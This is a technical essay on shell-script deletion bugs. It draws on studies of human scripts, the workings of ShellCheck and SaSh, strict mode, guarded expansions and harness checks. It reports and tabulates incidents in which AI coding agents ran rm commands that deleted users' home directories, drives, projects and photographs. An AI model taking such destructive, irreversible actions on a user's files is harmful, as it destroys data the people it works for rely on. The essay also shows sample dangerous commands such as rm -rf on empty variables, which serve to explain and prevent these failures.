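An older study looked more closely at expansion. Mazurak and Zdancewic (2007), in *ABASH*, describe a program that works out how a script's variables could expand without running the script. They tried it on 49 scripts from two popular download sites and found expansion bugs in 20. One script managed disk images and contained this command:

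```
rm -rf $IMAGE/var/tmp
```

Earlier in the script, `$IMAGE` becomes a directory path followed by the user's argument. Suppose the directory is `/srv/images` and the user types `"lab /etc x"`. Bash splits the result into `/srv/images/lab`, `/etc` and `x/var/tmp`, and `rm` deletes the system's settings in `/etc` if the user has permission.

Mazurak and Zdancewic also pointed out that a script may inherit any variable it doesn't set, with any value. They classed a bug as minor if sensible environment variables would prevent it, and ten scripts had a minor bug. But their scale measures what an attacker could do, and a "minor" bug of this kind can still delete a home directory by accident.

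One study found no expansion bugs in 60 startup scripts from Ubuntu, a version of Linux, most of them from long-established, well-tested software. Dong and colleagues also found fewer warnings in popular repositories, so what a model learns may depend a good deal on which scripts it was trained on.

The CoLiS project studied the small scripts inside packages for Debian, the version of Linux on which Ubuntu is based. These scripts run with full administrator rights whenever somebody installs, upgrades or removes a package. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, checked 28,814 of these scripts and reported 152 bugs. The later paper *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts* reports that Debian's developers have fixed more than two-thirds of the bugs.

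Most of these bugs were mundane. A simple text search found 95 breaches of Debian's written policy, such as scripts that didn't turn on the option to stop when a command fails. Another 29 scripts mixed up normal output and error messages when redirecting them. Becker and colleagues also ran a far more ambitious test, simulating what the scripts would do to a file system, but it revealed only five bugs.

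That number is low partly because the simulation could handle only 77% of the scripts. Wildcards were one of the main obstacles, so it would probably have skipped a script containing Steam's `"$STEAMROOT/"*`. The Debian scripts also offer few chances to mistake a variable's value, because only 3,008 of them contain a variable whose value changes.

More recently, Lazarek and colleagues, whose analysis of the Steam bug appeared earlier, ran their tool on open-source projects and found 70 new bugs in 44 of them. Judging by the descriptions in their appendix, 22 of these bugs are the same kind of error as the one in iTunes 25 years ago, in which a path with missing or faulty quotation marks lets a deletion reach more than its author intended. Twelve of the 22 are in one project, a compiler for network equipment.

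### Common errors and destructive errors

The most common errors usually do no harm. When an unquoted variable splits into several words, most commands only report an error. An unchecked `cd` matters only if it fails and the next command does something different in the wrong directory.

The danger comes from combinations. `rm` appears in a third of Dong and colleagues' scripts, more than any other of GNU's basic file and text tools. A script might contain these two lines:

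```
cd build
rm -rf *
```

If `build` doesn't exist, `rm` deletes the contents of the directory the script was already in. Dong and colleagues did not count the scripts that have an unchecked `cd` followed by a deletion, and that count would be a better measure of the risk than either figure alone.

Other destructive errors hardly appear in the counts. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues has a category for deletions caused by an empty variable, reused system variables or links that lead out of a directory. Such errors may still occur. If an error made up 2% of all Bash bugs, a random sample of 57 bugs would miss it about a third of the time.

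Lazarek and colleagues' collection of 116 bugs in 61 programs includes many more destructive errors because they looked for documented failures in places such as bug trackers and help forums. In one script, `mktemp` failed and the script went on to destroy data. An unset path in an installation script led opam, a package manager for the OCaml language, to delete a user's home directory. The collection helps explain how such disasters happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

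### Whether models copy these errors

Models learn from human scripts. OpenAI trained the original Codex, a code-completion model that has little in common with today's agent of the same name, on public GitHub repositories, where Dong and colleagues also found their scripts. AI companies publish much less about the training data of current models, but public code is almost certainly a large part of it.

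But people have also written a lot about shell errors. A model that has read thousands of scripts with unquoted variables has probably also read ShellCheck's advice to quote them and several accounts of the Steam bug. The inheritance argument covers only the scripts, so it gives no reason to expect a model to follow the bad examples more closely than the advice.

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested directly whether a model copies human bugs. They collected 16,899 single-statement bugs in Java programs that someone had later fixed. They gave the original Codex the code before each bug, let it continue, and compared its output with the faulty and corrected versions.

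Codex reproduced known bugs up to twice as often as it reproduced their fixes. It assigned about the same probability to its output in both cases, so those probabilities didn't help identify the bugs. The bugs it reproduced had taken developers longer to fix than the others. This fits the idea that models repeat code that is common in their training data, since a long-lived bug has more time to be copied elsewhere. However, some bugs may last only because they are hard to spot.

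Jesse and colleagues tested only places where a person had already made a mistake, so "twice as often" does not describe Codex's error rate in ordinary code. Most of its continuations matched neither the buggy code nor the fix. Adding an automatically written comment before the bug made most of the tested models reproduce fewer bugs, so the surrounding text matters as well as frequency. The study is also old, concerns Java, and used models that only completed text, whereas a current agent can run a command, read the error message and try again.

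Models also make errors that copying doesn't explain. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorted the faulty code of three models into ten patterns. About a fifth of the faulty samples were misinterpretations, where the code did something other than the task required. That study did not cover shell commands either, but an agent that mistakes a user's profile for a misplaced backup makes roughly this kind of error.

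The HOME deletions are a more serious problem for the argument that agents inherit their errors from human scripts, because an agent could produce them by copying correct code. A test script that sets HOME to a temporary directory and deletes $HOME at the end works in one shell, and may become dangerous only when an agent splits it across calls. A count of bugs in human scripts would miss this risk because the original script has no bug.

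### Agent incidents by class

Six of the programs in Lazarek and colleagues' collection are commands from Claude. Two of them are the home directory deletions of November and December 2025. The other four come from Claude Code's bug tracker:

- In issue 17410, `cd` failed and `rm -rf *` ran anyway, deleting a whole project. The user blamed Claude Code for losing track of the working directory after an interruption.
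- In issue 24319, the user reported that Claude Code had treated line breaks as spaces. If that happens to `rm -rf cache` followed by `ls src` on the next line, the shell runs `rm -rf cache ls src` and deletes `src`.
- In issue 24787, Claude Code ran `mkdir -p` and later removed the directory to undo its work. `mkdir -p` succeeds silently if the directory already exists, and this one already had files in it.
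- In issue 17925, Claude Code apparently tried to discard some output by sending it to `nul`. That works in Windows' `cmd`, but Bash writes the output to a file of that name.

The following table adds these four to the incidents from earlier sections. "In collection" means that Lazarek and colleagues analysed the command.

| Class | Incident | Command published | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty variable | Mythic Society archive, Claude Code | Yes | Clear from the command |
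| Empty variable | Wolak's files, Claude Code | No | Inferred from error messages |
| Quoting | Directory named `~`, Claude Code | Yes | Clear from the command |
| Quoting | `rm -rf ~` during a web demo, Cursor | Yes | Unknown |
| Quoting | F: drive, Codex | Only described | Inferred |
| Quoting | `qa,comma` folder, Codex | Yes | Inferred |
| Quoting | `Nekolyst Projects` folder, Codex | Yes, perhaps altered | Inferred |
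| Quoting | C: drive, Antigravity | Only in the agent's account | Inferred |
| Quoting | C: drive, Cursor | In part | Inferred |
| Quoting | Session log run as a script, Codex | No | Inferred |
| Quoting | Issue 24319, Claude Code | In collection | User's account |
| Quoting | Issue 17925, Claude Code | In collection | Inferred |
| Clobbering | Shumer's Mac, Codex | Yes | Inferred |
| Clobbering | Other HOME deletions, Codex | No | OpenAI's account |
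| Clobbering | Guillemot's home directory, Claude Code | No | Press account |
| Wrong place | 614 junctions, Claude Code | No | User's account |
| Wrong place | Missing folder, Gemini CLI | Only described | Inferred |
| Wrong place | Stray `~/`, Claude Code | Yes | Inferred |
| Wrong place | Windows profile, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Inferred |
| Wrong place | Family photographs, Claude Cowork | No | Unknown |
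| Wrong place | Issue 17410, Claude Code | In collection | User's account |
| Wrong place | Issue 24787, Claude Code | In collection | User's account |
| Unclassified | Kudish's home directory, Codex | No | Unknown |

The cause is clear from the command in only two of the 23 rows. Publishing the full sessions could move several of the others to a different class.

Quoting errors are the largest class here and the largest group in Dong and colleagues' hand-sorted sample, but this is weak support for the inheritance argument because the errors themselves differ. The human ones mostly involve missing quotation marks around a value that Bash then splits or expands. Five of the agent cases probably involve a backslash that PowerShell and `cmd` interpret differently, and none clearly involves an unquoted variable. The studies of human scripts covered only Bash and similar shells, so they could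 not have found the Windows error.

The difference may exist partly because agents use fewer variables. Of the eight commands that users or reporters have published in full, only the Mythic Society's contains a variable. The others name their target directly or use `~`. Using few variables makes sense for an agent whose variables often disappear between calls, and it would make unquoted variables less of a problem.

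Agents' errors most closely match those in the shell-script studies when it comes to handling failure. Dong and colleagues found scripts that assumed a directory existed or that an earlier command had worked, and the Gemini CLI loss and issue 17410 fit that description. Lazarek and colleagues' collection includes a similar human case to the Gemini CLI loss, in which a user moved files one at a time to a directory that might not exist. Agents do seem to repeat a common human error here, whether or not they learned it from scripts.

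### Limits of the incident data

The table includes an incident only if somebody lost files, noticed, and wrote about it publicly. When an agent forgets to quote a path containing a space, the command usually fails and the agent corrects it in the next call. The table therefore gives little indication of how often agents make this mistake.

Nobody publishes how many commands agents run safely, so nobody can use these incidents to calculate a rate or compare products. Anthropic's agents account for 12 of the 23 rows, but that may only be because more people use them or their bug tracker is easier to search. Four of the 12 are there because Lazarek and colleagues collected them.

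Agents are also hard to compare with the script studies. A saved script may run thousands of times on different computers, so it will eventually run on one with a space in a disk's name. An agent's command often runs once, in a directory the agent has just examined, which makes some errors less likely to matter. But a reviewer can read a saved script's assumptions in one file, while an agent's assumptions may be spread over dozens of calls.

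ShellCheck's warnings are not failures either. Many of the unchecked `cd` commands in Dong and colleagues' collection go to a directory that always exists, so they will never cause a problem. The 80.9% is therefore not the share of scripts that are broken, and it gives no reason to expect agents to fail at anything like that rate.

A better test of the inheritance argument would be to run ShellCheck on a large random sample of agents' commands and compare the results with Dong and colleagues' figures. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could draw the sample from their own employees' sessions. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, though researchers are already working on model-written Bash. *BashCoder-R1* (2026), for example, proposes a way to train models to write more robust scripts.

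## What a linter can catch

ShellCheck warns about the `rm` lines in Steam's and Bumblebee's scripts, but not about `rm -rf "$HOME"`. Its developers added those checks after the two scripts had deleted the wrong files. When Lazarek and colleagues ran a 2015 version of ShellCheck on Steam's script, it gave no relevant warning.

### How ShellCheck works

ShellCheck first parses a script into a syntax tree, which records which words form each command, which of them are quoted and which commands run in a subshell. Many small checks then search the tree for known patterns, and some also follow a variable from one line to another. By default, ShellCheck also analyzes how data flows through the script, according to the manual for version 0.10.0 published by Debian. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) called ShellCheck "purely syntactic", which is no longer quite true.

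ShellCheck doesn't run the script or look at the user's variables or files. According to Debian's *shellcheck.1.md*, it reads other files that the script loads only if the user lists them or turns that feature on. It supports Bash and a few similar shells, but not zsh, PowerShell or `cmd`.

Hackage, a library of Haskell software, has the source code of version 0.9.0, which shows how the main deletion check works:

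1. ShellCheck looks for an `rm` command with a recursive option.
2. It removes every variable from each path, as if the variable were empty, and keeps the wildcards.
3. It compares what is left with a list of 15 locations, including `/`, `/home` and `/usr`, and with patterns for their contents.

If `STEAMROOT` is empty, `"$STEAMROOT/"*` in Steam's command becomes `/*`, which is on ShellCheck's list of dangerous paths, so ShellCheck gives warning SC2115. If `HOME` is empty, `rm -rf "$HOME"` becomes `rm -rf ""`, and ShellCheck gives no warning. This is correct for an empty variable, because the command deletes nothing, but the check doesn't consider what happens if the variable holds the wrong path.

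The same check gives warning SC2114 if a script names one of the 15 locations directly. ShellCheck's documentation uses Bumblebee's line, with its stray space after `/usr`, as the example. The list includes `/home` but not `/home/ana`, `~`, or `/Users`, where Macs keep home directories.

SC2115 also has a gap, because it skips any variable with a default value, even an empty one. `rm -rf "${DIR:-}/"*` therefore passes, although it deletes the contents of the root directory when `DIR` is empty. People often write `${DIR:-}` to keep `set -u` from stopping a script, so someone could easily make this mistake.

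### Other warnings that bear on deletion

Several other warnings concern the errors in earlier sections:

- SC2086 marks an unquoted variable, such as `$2` in Apple's iTunes installer.
- SC2164 marks a `cd` without a check that it succeeded. According to ShellCheck's *SC2164*, it stays silent if the `cd` is on the left of `&&` or `||`. It also stays silent if `set -e` appears anywhere in the script, even though that won't always prevent the problem.
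- SC2097 and SC2098 come as a pair. They mark an assignment at the start of a command and a variable in the same command that Bash expands too early to use the new value.
- SC2030 and SC2031 are also a pair, for a variable that changes in a subshell and a later line that uses it outside. ShellCheck's *SC2031* lists many ways to create a subshell and warns that ShellCheck may not catch them all.
- SC2064 marks a `trap` in double quotes, because Bash expands its variables immediately. Code Climate's *Use single quotes, otherwise this expands now rather than when signalled*, a copy of ShellCheck's text, makes an exception for writers who want the current value.
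- SC2155 marks lines such as `export DIR=$(mktemp -d)`. If `mktemp` fails, `export` still reports success, so a later check for failure won't notice. ShellCheck's *SC2155* recommends assigning the variable first and exporting it on the next line.

ShellCheck ranks its messages as error, warning, info or style. Output from netdev, the Linux kernel's networking project, shows SC2086, the message about unquoted variables, ranked as "info". SC2030 and SC2031, which are about subshells, have the same rank. A harness that hides everything below "warning" would therefore hide all three.

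### Steam, Bumblebee and the HOME sequences

The table below applies these rules to the human incidents and the five HOME sequences, assuming the shell is Bash. Its results come from ShellCheck's documentation and source code, not from running the program.

| Command or sequence | What fires | Does it point to the dangerous step? |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | SC2115, SC2086 | Yes |
| Bumblebee | SC2114 | Yes |
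| iTunes | SC2086 | Yes |
| (a) first call: set HOME | SC2155 | No |
| (a) second call: delete `$HOME` | Nothing | No |
| (b) assignment and `rm` in one command | SC2097, SC2098 | Yes |
| (b) with `rm` after `&&` | Nothing | No |
| (b) with an inner shell | SC2097, SC2098 | Yes |
| (c) HOME set in parentheses | SC2030, SC2031, SC2155 | Yes |
| (c) HOME set in a pipeline | SC2030, SC2031 | Yes |
| (d) failed `mktemp`, then `/*` | SC2115, SC2155 | Yes |
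| (e) trap that expands too early | SC2064, SC2155 | Yes |
| (e) trap that expands too late | SC2155 | No |

Only ShellCheck's SC2115 warning flags the deletion in the Steam script. SC2086 flags the unquoted `$PWD` in the line that sets `STEAMROOT`, but the missing quotes didn't cause the deletion. SC2164 doesn't flag the failed `cd` because `&&` follows it, and SC2155 doesn't apply because `STEAMROOT` is set by a plain assignment.

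SC2155 doesn't help find the dangerous HOME sequences, because it fires on `export HOME=$(mktemp -d)` wherever that line appears, including in scripts that handle HOME safely.

Sequence (a) passes because neither call contains a pattern that ShellCheck treats as a dangerous deletion. Joining the two calls before checking them wouldn't help, since the combined script is safe in a single shell. ShellCheck warns when a script overwrites PATH (SC2123) but not when it overwrites HOME, although overwriting PATH usually does far less damage.

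A different variable name would make the two-call error easier to catch. If the second call is `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR/"*`, SC2115 fires on that call alone. If it is `rm -rf "$scratch"`, another warning, SC2154, fires because the call never assigns `scratch`. ShellCheck does not give SC2154 for uppercase names, which usually come from the environment.

ShellCheck's *SC2097* warns about commands that set a variable and expand it on the same line. It suggests putting the assignment on its own line, which works in a script. But if an agent sets `HOME` in a separate call and the value doesn't carry over to the next one, a command to delete `$HOME` would delete the real home directory. The same page advises users to ignore the warning in "strange and fabricated scenarios" where a script and a program use one variable name for different purposes. It describes such a clash as hard to conceive because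 scripts should use lowercase names, but the GPT-5.6 deletions came from a similar clash.

In sequence (e), ShellCheck recommends single quotes. This fixes the first version but not the second, which already has single quotes and is dangerous partly because of them.

ShellCheck would have done worse on the agent commands that users and reporters have published in full. Two of the eight are for PowerShell, which it can't read, and none of the other six would trigger a deletion warning. Five name a home directory directly or with `~`, and the Mythic Society command has its `rm` inside a string that ShellCheck doesn't parse as a command. ShellCheck might sometimes catch an earlier step, though. Its SC2088 check flags a quoted `~`, so it would have flagged the backup script that created a directory named `~`.

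### Analysing what a script does

Two scripts can contain the same `rm` line when only one of them is dangerous. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, demonstrate this with two attempts to repair Steam's script. The first deletes files only if the directory is not `/`:

```
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" != "/" ]; then
  rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*
fi
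```

`realpath` prints the full path of a directory after following any symbolic links. The second attempt uses `=` instead of `!=`, so it runs `rm` only when doing so would delete everything. ShellCheck can't distinguish this version from the correct one with `!=`.

The paper proposes *symbolic execution*, which works through a script with unknown values in place of real ones. Wherever the script could go two ways, the analysis follows both and records what must be true in each. Lazarek and colleagues later built a tool called SaSh on this idea. It analyses Steam's script as follows:

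1. SaSh treats the script's name and the environment variables as unknown.
2. At the `cd`, it considers two cases. If `cd` succeeds, STEAMROOT holds the path of a directory. If it fails, STEAMROOT is empty.
3. SaSh follows both cases to the `rm` line, where it looks up a description of what `rm` does to its arguments.
4. It then uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to find out whether `rm` could delete a critical directory. In the case where `cd` failed, it could.

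SaSh found the bug in 4.8 seconds. It didn't give that warning for a repaired version that first checks that STEAMROOT isn't empty.

The `realpath` repair can still delete from the root, although the 2025 paper says its `rm` line never will in any environment. If `realpath` isn't installed, the command prints nothing, and the empty string passes the check because it differs from `/`. If STEAMROOT is also empty, the script then deletes `/*`.

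SaSh would probably miss this, because it assumes that commands succeed unless the script itself tests for failure. Lazarek and colleagues chose that rule because almost any command can fail, and a tool that followed every failure would take far too long and warn about nearly every script. A clean result from SaSh therefore doesn't prove a script safe, although the hope in the 2025 paper was for guarantees about every possible execution.

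### How much better the deeper analysis does

Lazarek and colleagues compared SaSh with ShellCheck 0.11.0 on their 61 faulty programs. They also rewrote the bugs that ShellCheck had caught, keeping the behaviour the same:

| Test | ShellCheck | SaSh |
|---|---|---|
| Documented bugs found, out of 116 | 42 | 115 |
| Rewritten bugs found, out of 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Bugs still reported after their repair | 7 | 0 |

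The first row overstates ShellCheck's performance because any related warning counted as a catch, even if it didn't describe the bug. One database backup script also accounts for 18 of its 42 catches. Without that script, ShellCheck found 24 of 98 bugs, about a quarter.

The backup script used `//` for comments, as many programming languages do. *A shell script that deleted a database*, a post on the blog of ShellCheck's author, Vidar Holen, shows the effect in a shortened script:

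```
DIR=/data/tmp    // The directory to delete
rm -rf $DIR/*    // Now delete it
```

In a shell, `//` means the root directory. On the first line, Bash therefore tries to run `//` as a program, with DIR set only for that program. On the next line DIR is empty, so `$DIR/*` becomes `/*`. GNU's `rm` won't delete `//` but, as in the Steam case, deletes whatever `/*` matches.

ShellCheck caught none of the rewritten bugs, which shows how fragile its patterns are. One rewrite moves the slash from Steam's `rm` command to the line that sets `STEAMROOT`, leaving `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*`. Without the variable, only `*` remains, and that isn't on ShellCheck's list. But Lazarek and colleagues wrote these versions to test that weakness, so the result doesn't show how often programmers or agents would avoid the warnings by accident.

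SaSh's near-perfect score also calls for some caution, because its developers chose the kinds of bug it looks for after reviewing the same programs it was scored on. The 70 new bugs they found in open-source projects are better evidence, and maintainers had accepted 27 of the repairs by the time the paper was written. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms they discarded while finding those bugs. They tested for false alarms on repaired versions of the faulty programs. They also ran SaSh on 119 working scripts, which would have been a good test for false alarms, but reported only how long it took.

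SaSh finished 77 of those 119 scripts within a second and 110 within a minute. Three were still unfinished after an hour. Long scripts are hard to analyze because each test can double the number of cases, so SaSh first explores the branches that contain destructive commands. This order reduced the time to find the first `debootstrap` bug from more than an hour to under 30 seconds.

People also have to describe each external command to SaSh by hand. SaSh treats a command without a description as having no effect. *Caruca* (2025) aims to automate this work. It runs a command in many test situations, records the command's requests to the operating system, and compares the files before and after. It then derives what the command needs to succeed and what the command changes.

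SaSh missed only the second `debootstrap` bug, in which the script deleted a directory that the user had named. SaSh could warn about every deletion of this kind, but most of them are intentional. A linter would have the same problem with Opus 5's deletion of a Windows profile.

SaSh should catch some of the HOME sequences but not all. It would miss the deletion in both versions of (e) because it doesn't analyse `trap`. It should catch (c) because it keeps changes inside a subshell separate. It should also flag the second call of (a) on its own, since the paper lists `rm -rf "$HOME"` as an example of deleting a critical path. However, that warning would be a false alarm in a persistent session where HOME holds a scratch directory.

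### Linters in an agent's command loop

A harness could check each command before running it and return any warning to the model. The model could then rewrite the command without interrupting the user, so an occasional false alarm would be less disruptive than if a person had to deal with it.

A linter can check short commands fast enough to be practical. SaSh detected the bugs in all six of the Claude commands in Lazarek and colleagues' collection, taking between 0.04 and 0.12 seconds per command. But that test used commands already known to be faulty and ran outside any agent's loop. In ordinary use, nearly all commands are harmless. If one command in 10,000 would destroy something important and a checker wrongly stopped 1% of the rest, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every disaster it could prevent.

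A harness that stopped at every ShellCheck message would be impractical, because most of the human-written scripts in Dong and colleagues' study had at least one. It could instead stop only for SC2114 and SC2115, but neither would have caught any of the six published commands for Unix-style shells.

The coding agent Shelley has a narrower check, designed for the commands that agents get wrong. It blocks `rm -rf` on `~`, `$HOME`, the root directory, `.git` directories and broad wildcards (Zeyliger, 2026, *shelley*). The agent has to spell out the path instead, and the check reminds it to consider asking the user first.

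This rule would have stopped three of the six commands: the two that deleted `~` and the one with the stray `~/`. It would also help with sequence (a), because an agent that believes HOME is `/tmp/build-7` would have to type that path, and the command would then delete the right directory. But it would block some legitimate clean-up, such as the last line of a test script that has safely set HOME to a scratch directory.

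Shelley's check applies only if the command has both the `r` and `f` options, and the change describes `rm -r .git` as a safe variant, which is too optimistic. Without `f`, `rm` prompts only for write-protected files, and only when its input comes from a terminal, which an agent's shell may not have. Hansen ran `rm -r ~` at a terminal and had lost almost everything before the first prompt appeared.

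Requiring a full path wouldn't have helped Shumer or the developer whose profile Opus 5 deleted, because both commands already used one.

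## What strict modes and guarded expansions can catch

A linter has to judge a command before its variables have values. The shell expands those variables just before it runs the command, so it can check at that moment whether a value is missing. Bash doesn't do this by default, but one line at the top of a script turns on this check and two others:

```
set -euo pipefail
```

Programmers call this *strict mode*, although the name is unofficial. GNU's *The Set Builtin*, part of the Bash manual, defines the three options:

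- `set -e` makes the shell exit when a command returns a nonzero exit status, which usually means that it failed.
- `set -u` makes it an error to expand an unset variable. The shell then exits, unless somebody is typing commands into it.
- `pipefail` changes the exit status of a pipeline. Normally only the last command counts, so `mktemp -d | cat` succeeds even if `mktemp` fails. With `pipefail`, the pipeline fails if any of its commands does.

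A *guarded expansion* checks one variable at the point where a command uses it. `${DIR:?}` expands to the value of DIR if it has one. Otherwise the shell prints an error and exits without running the command. The Open Group (2024), which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix shells, also defines a form without the colon, which accepts an empty value:

| Form | DIR is unset | DIR is empty | DIR holds the wrong path |
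|---|---|---|---|
| `$DIR` under `set -u` | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| `${DIR?}` | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| `${DIR:?}` | Stops | Stops | Continues |

`set -e` has several exceptions. The shell carries on if the command that failed is:

- in the condition of an `if`, `while` or `until`
- in a list joined by `&&` or `||`, anywhere except at the end
- in a pipeline, anywhere except at the end, unless `pipefail` is on
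- after a `!`, which reverses the status

Scripts need exceptions like these because the test in `if [ -d build ]` returns a nonzero status whenever the directory is missing, and the script should then take its other branch instead of exiting.

### Steam and other missing values

Virtual Curiosities quotes the original line that set STEAMROOT:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
```

`set -u` accepts an empty STEAMROOT, but `set -e` would have stopped the script at this line:

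1. The failed `cd` stands before `&&`, so it falls under an exception.
2. The subshell still ends with the nonzero status of `cd`.
3. An assignment with no command after it takes the status of the `$(...)` inside it, so the assignment fails too.
4. No exception covers the assignment, so the shell exits long before it reaches `rm`.

If `cd` succeeds, `echo` prints a path, so this line can leave STEAMROOT empty only if it fails. `set -e` would therefore probably have stopped the script before it deleted keyvin's files, even though nobody knows why his STEAMROOT was empty.

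Small changes to the line would remove that protection. `export STEAMROOT="$(...)"` would hide the failure from `set -e`, the problem that ShellCheck's SC2155 warns about. Replacing `&&` with a semicolon would be worse, because `echo` would print the working directory after the failed `cd`, and the script would later empty that directory. `set -e` would not prevent this, because Bash turns it off inside `$(...)` unless Bash is in POSIX mode. Jane Street's *When Bash Scripts Bite* shows this behavior with a function that keeps running after a failed command.

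According to Hackaday, a second, unset variable triggered the deletion. If the script expanded that variable in the ordinary way, `set -u` would still have stopped it there.

The surest fix is to guard the variable in the deletion itself with `rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*`, as ShellCheck also recommends. For paths that come straight from a `$(...)`, Code Climate reproduces advice to store the output in a variable first and guard that, because even an obviously correct command can fail and return nothing when the system runs out of resources.

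Strict mode would also have worked in the Kyoto case. Shell options belong to the running shell rather than the script file, so a `set -u` near the top of HPE's old script would have stayed in effect after HPE overwrote the file. Bash would then have stopped at the undefined variable instead of starting `find`.

Of the agent commands published in full, strict mode would have stopped only the Mythic Society's, which expanded `$1` in a shell that had no arguments. The Open Group says `set -u` is meant to catch misspelt variable names and unset arguments like this one. With the option on, the outer shell would have reported an error before `find` started.

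### Why the HOME sequences pass

In the second call of sequence (a), HOME is set to `/Users/ana`. The variable isn't empty, the directory exists, and every command succeeds. Strict mode and `${HOME:?}` check only whether HOME has a value, so they don't catch a wrong one.

The same applies to (b), (c) and (e). Only (d) leaves HOME empty, after `mktemp` fails. `set -u` doesn't catch this because HOME is empty rather than unset, and `set -e` doesn't catch it because `export` masks the exit status of `mktemp`. `${HOME:?}` stops the deletion.

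A report on Launchpad, which hosts Ubuntu's bug tracker, shows what difference the variable's name makes. A user with more than ten years of Linux experience wiped a file system by leaving out a semicolon after an assignment. The command was probably something like this:

```
f=/path/to/somedir rm -rf /$f
```

This is the mistake in sequence (b), with `f` in place of HOME. `f` had no earlier value, so `rm` received `/`, and `set -u` would have stopped the command. HOME nearly always has an earlier value, so `set -u` usually won't catch the same mistake there.

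To catch a wrong value, a script has to know what the right one looks like. If `mktemp` created the directory as `/tmp/run.` followed by random characters, the cleanup could test for that:

```
case $HOME in
  /tmp/run.*) rm -rf "$HOME" ;;
  *) echo "Unexpected HOME: $HOME" >&2 ;;
esac
```

In sequence (a), this prints a message and deletes nothing. But anyone careful enough to write it would probably have already given the scratch directory its own variable.

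### Making HOME readonly

`readonly HOME` makes the shell refuse any later change to HOME. The Open Group specifies that `export` and `read` can't change such a variable either. This looks like a direct answer to the GPT-5.6 deletions. On its own, though, it makes a harmless script dangerous:

```
readonly HOME
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

Without the first line, this script deletes a scratch directory. With that line, `export` prints an error, Bash continues, and `rm` deletes the user's real home directory. `set -e` is necessary here because it ends the script when `export` fails.

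The next table follows from Bash's rules. It assumes that the tests pass and that each call starts with the options or `readonly` line in question.

| Sequence | Strict mode | `${HOME:?}` | `readonly HOME` | `readonly HOME` and strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Deletes home | Deletes home | Deletes home | Stops the first call only |
| (b) | Deletes home | Deletes home | Deletes home | Deletes home |
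| (c) | Deletes home | Deletes home | Deletes home | Stops |
| (d) | Deletes `/*` | Stops | Empties home | Stops |
| (e) early expansion | Deletes home | Deletes home | Deletes home | Deletes home |
| (e) late expansion | Deletes home | Deletes home | Deletes home | Stops |

In (a), the first call at least ends with an error that mentions HOME. An agent that ignores that error and runs the second call still deletes the home directory.

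Sequence (b) is not caught because Bash, outside POSIX mode, reports the forbidden assignment and then runs the command anyway. In the early version of (e), the trap already contains `rm -rf '/Users/ana'` when `export` fails. `set -e` then ends the script, which triggers the trap.

A readonly HOME also makes it unsafe to run tests with `HOME="$scratch" ./run-tests`, because the shell would print an error and then run them with HOME still set to the user's real home directory. `env HOME="$scratch" ./run-tests` still works, because `env` is a separate program and a child process inherits a variable's value but not its readonly status.

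### Options that disappear between calls

If an agent runs `set -euo pipefail` in one call, the setting may no longer apply in the next. The *Shell Tool* documentation for Docker's agent harness describes a fresh shell for every call, with no state carried over, and Claude Code and Codex also normally start a new process each time. The agent would have to repeat the line in every call, or the harness would have to add it.

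A harness that starts a new shell can pass the options as it does so:

```
bash -euo pipefail -c 'cd build; rm -rf *'
```

If `build` doesn't exist, this stops at `cd`. A harness can also put the options in a file that it loads before each command. Codex has had a suitable file since OpenAI's *POSIX unification and snapshot sessions*, a code change that made it save a snapshot of the user's shell and load it for every command. Claude Code users can set the options in their shell startup file, because the harness applies the options it finds there. They should turn them on only for non-interactive shells, or a mistyped command will close their own terminal. On Ubuntu, the lines also have to go near the top of `.bashrc`, because the standard version makes non-interactive shells stop reading the file early.

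Bash also takes options from its environment. The variable SHELLOPTS can list them, and BASH_ENV can name a file for Bash to read before it runs a script. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains how an administrator can set variables for everyone in an organisation, so a company could in principle impose strict mode this way. But child processes inherit these variables, so every Bash script the agent starts would run in strict mode, including installers and build scripts never tested with it.

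Strict mode can cause a persistent session to lose its state. Anthropic's sample code for developers sends commands to one Bash process through a pipe. If the agent turns on `set -e` there, the first command that fails ends the whole session. The application then has to start a new session, in which HOME has its original value again, so the danger is the same as after a timeout. The harness could keep the session alive by running each command in a subshell, but that would discard the variables and directory changes the session is meant to preserve.

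### When a nonzero status is not an error

`set -e` is awkward for agents because many commands use their exit status to answer a question. `grep` returns 1 when it finds nothing. Suppose an agent has renamed a function and runs this:

```
grep -rn oldName src
npm test
```

If the agent has removed every use of the old name, `grep` finds no match and returns 1, so `set -e` ends the call with an error before the tests run.

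Claude Code faces the same ambiguity when it reports results to the model. According to Anthropic, it accepts an exit status of 1 as a valid result from ten commands, including `grep`, `diff`, `find` and `test`. It treats 1 from any other command as a failure, even from `cmp`, where it only means that two files differ. Bash has no such list, so `set -e` stops the script when any of these commands returns 1.

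Strict modes can also make scripts fail in ways that are harder to predict. The wiki page *Why doesn't set -e … do what I expected* gives the example of a counter that starts at 0. `let i++` returns 1 if the expression's value is 0, so under `set -e` the script exits the first time it counts something. `pipefail` can cause a similar failure with `head -n1`, which prints one line and exits. If the program before it is still writing, that program fails, and so does the pipeline. Whether this happens depends on how much output there is. Agents use `head` to keep long output out of the conversation, so they would run into this regularly.

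Adding `|| true` lets a command fail without stopping the script. That works well for a single `grep`, but an agent that has had a few calls stopped by false alarms may start adding it everywhere, including after a `cd`.

### The dispute over `set -e`

The same wiki page argues against using `set -e` at all. Most programming languages can detect their own errors, but a shell mainly runs other programs and gets an exit code from each, so it can't tell an important failure from a search that found nothing. Shell developers therefore added exceptions case by case, and the rules now differ between shells and between versions of Bash.

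The exception for functions is the most dangerous one for deletions:

```
set -e
clean() {
  cd build
  rm -rf *
}
clean || echo "Cleaning failed"
```

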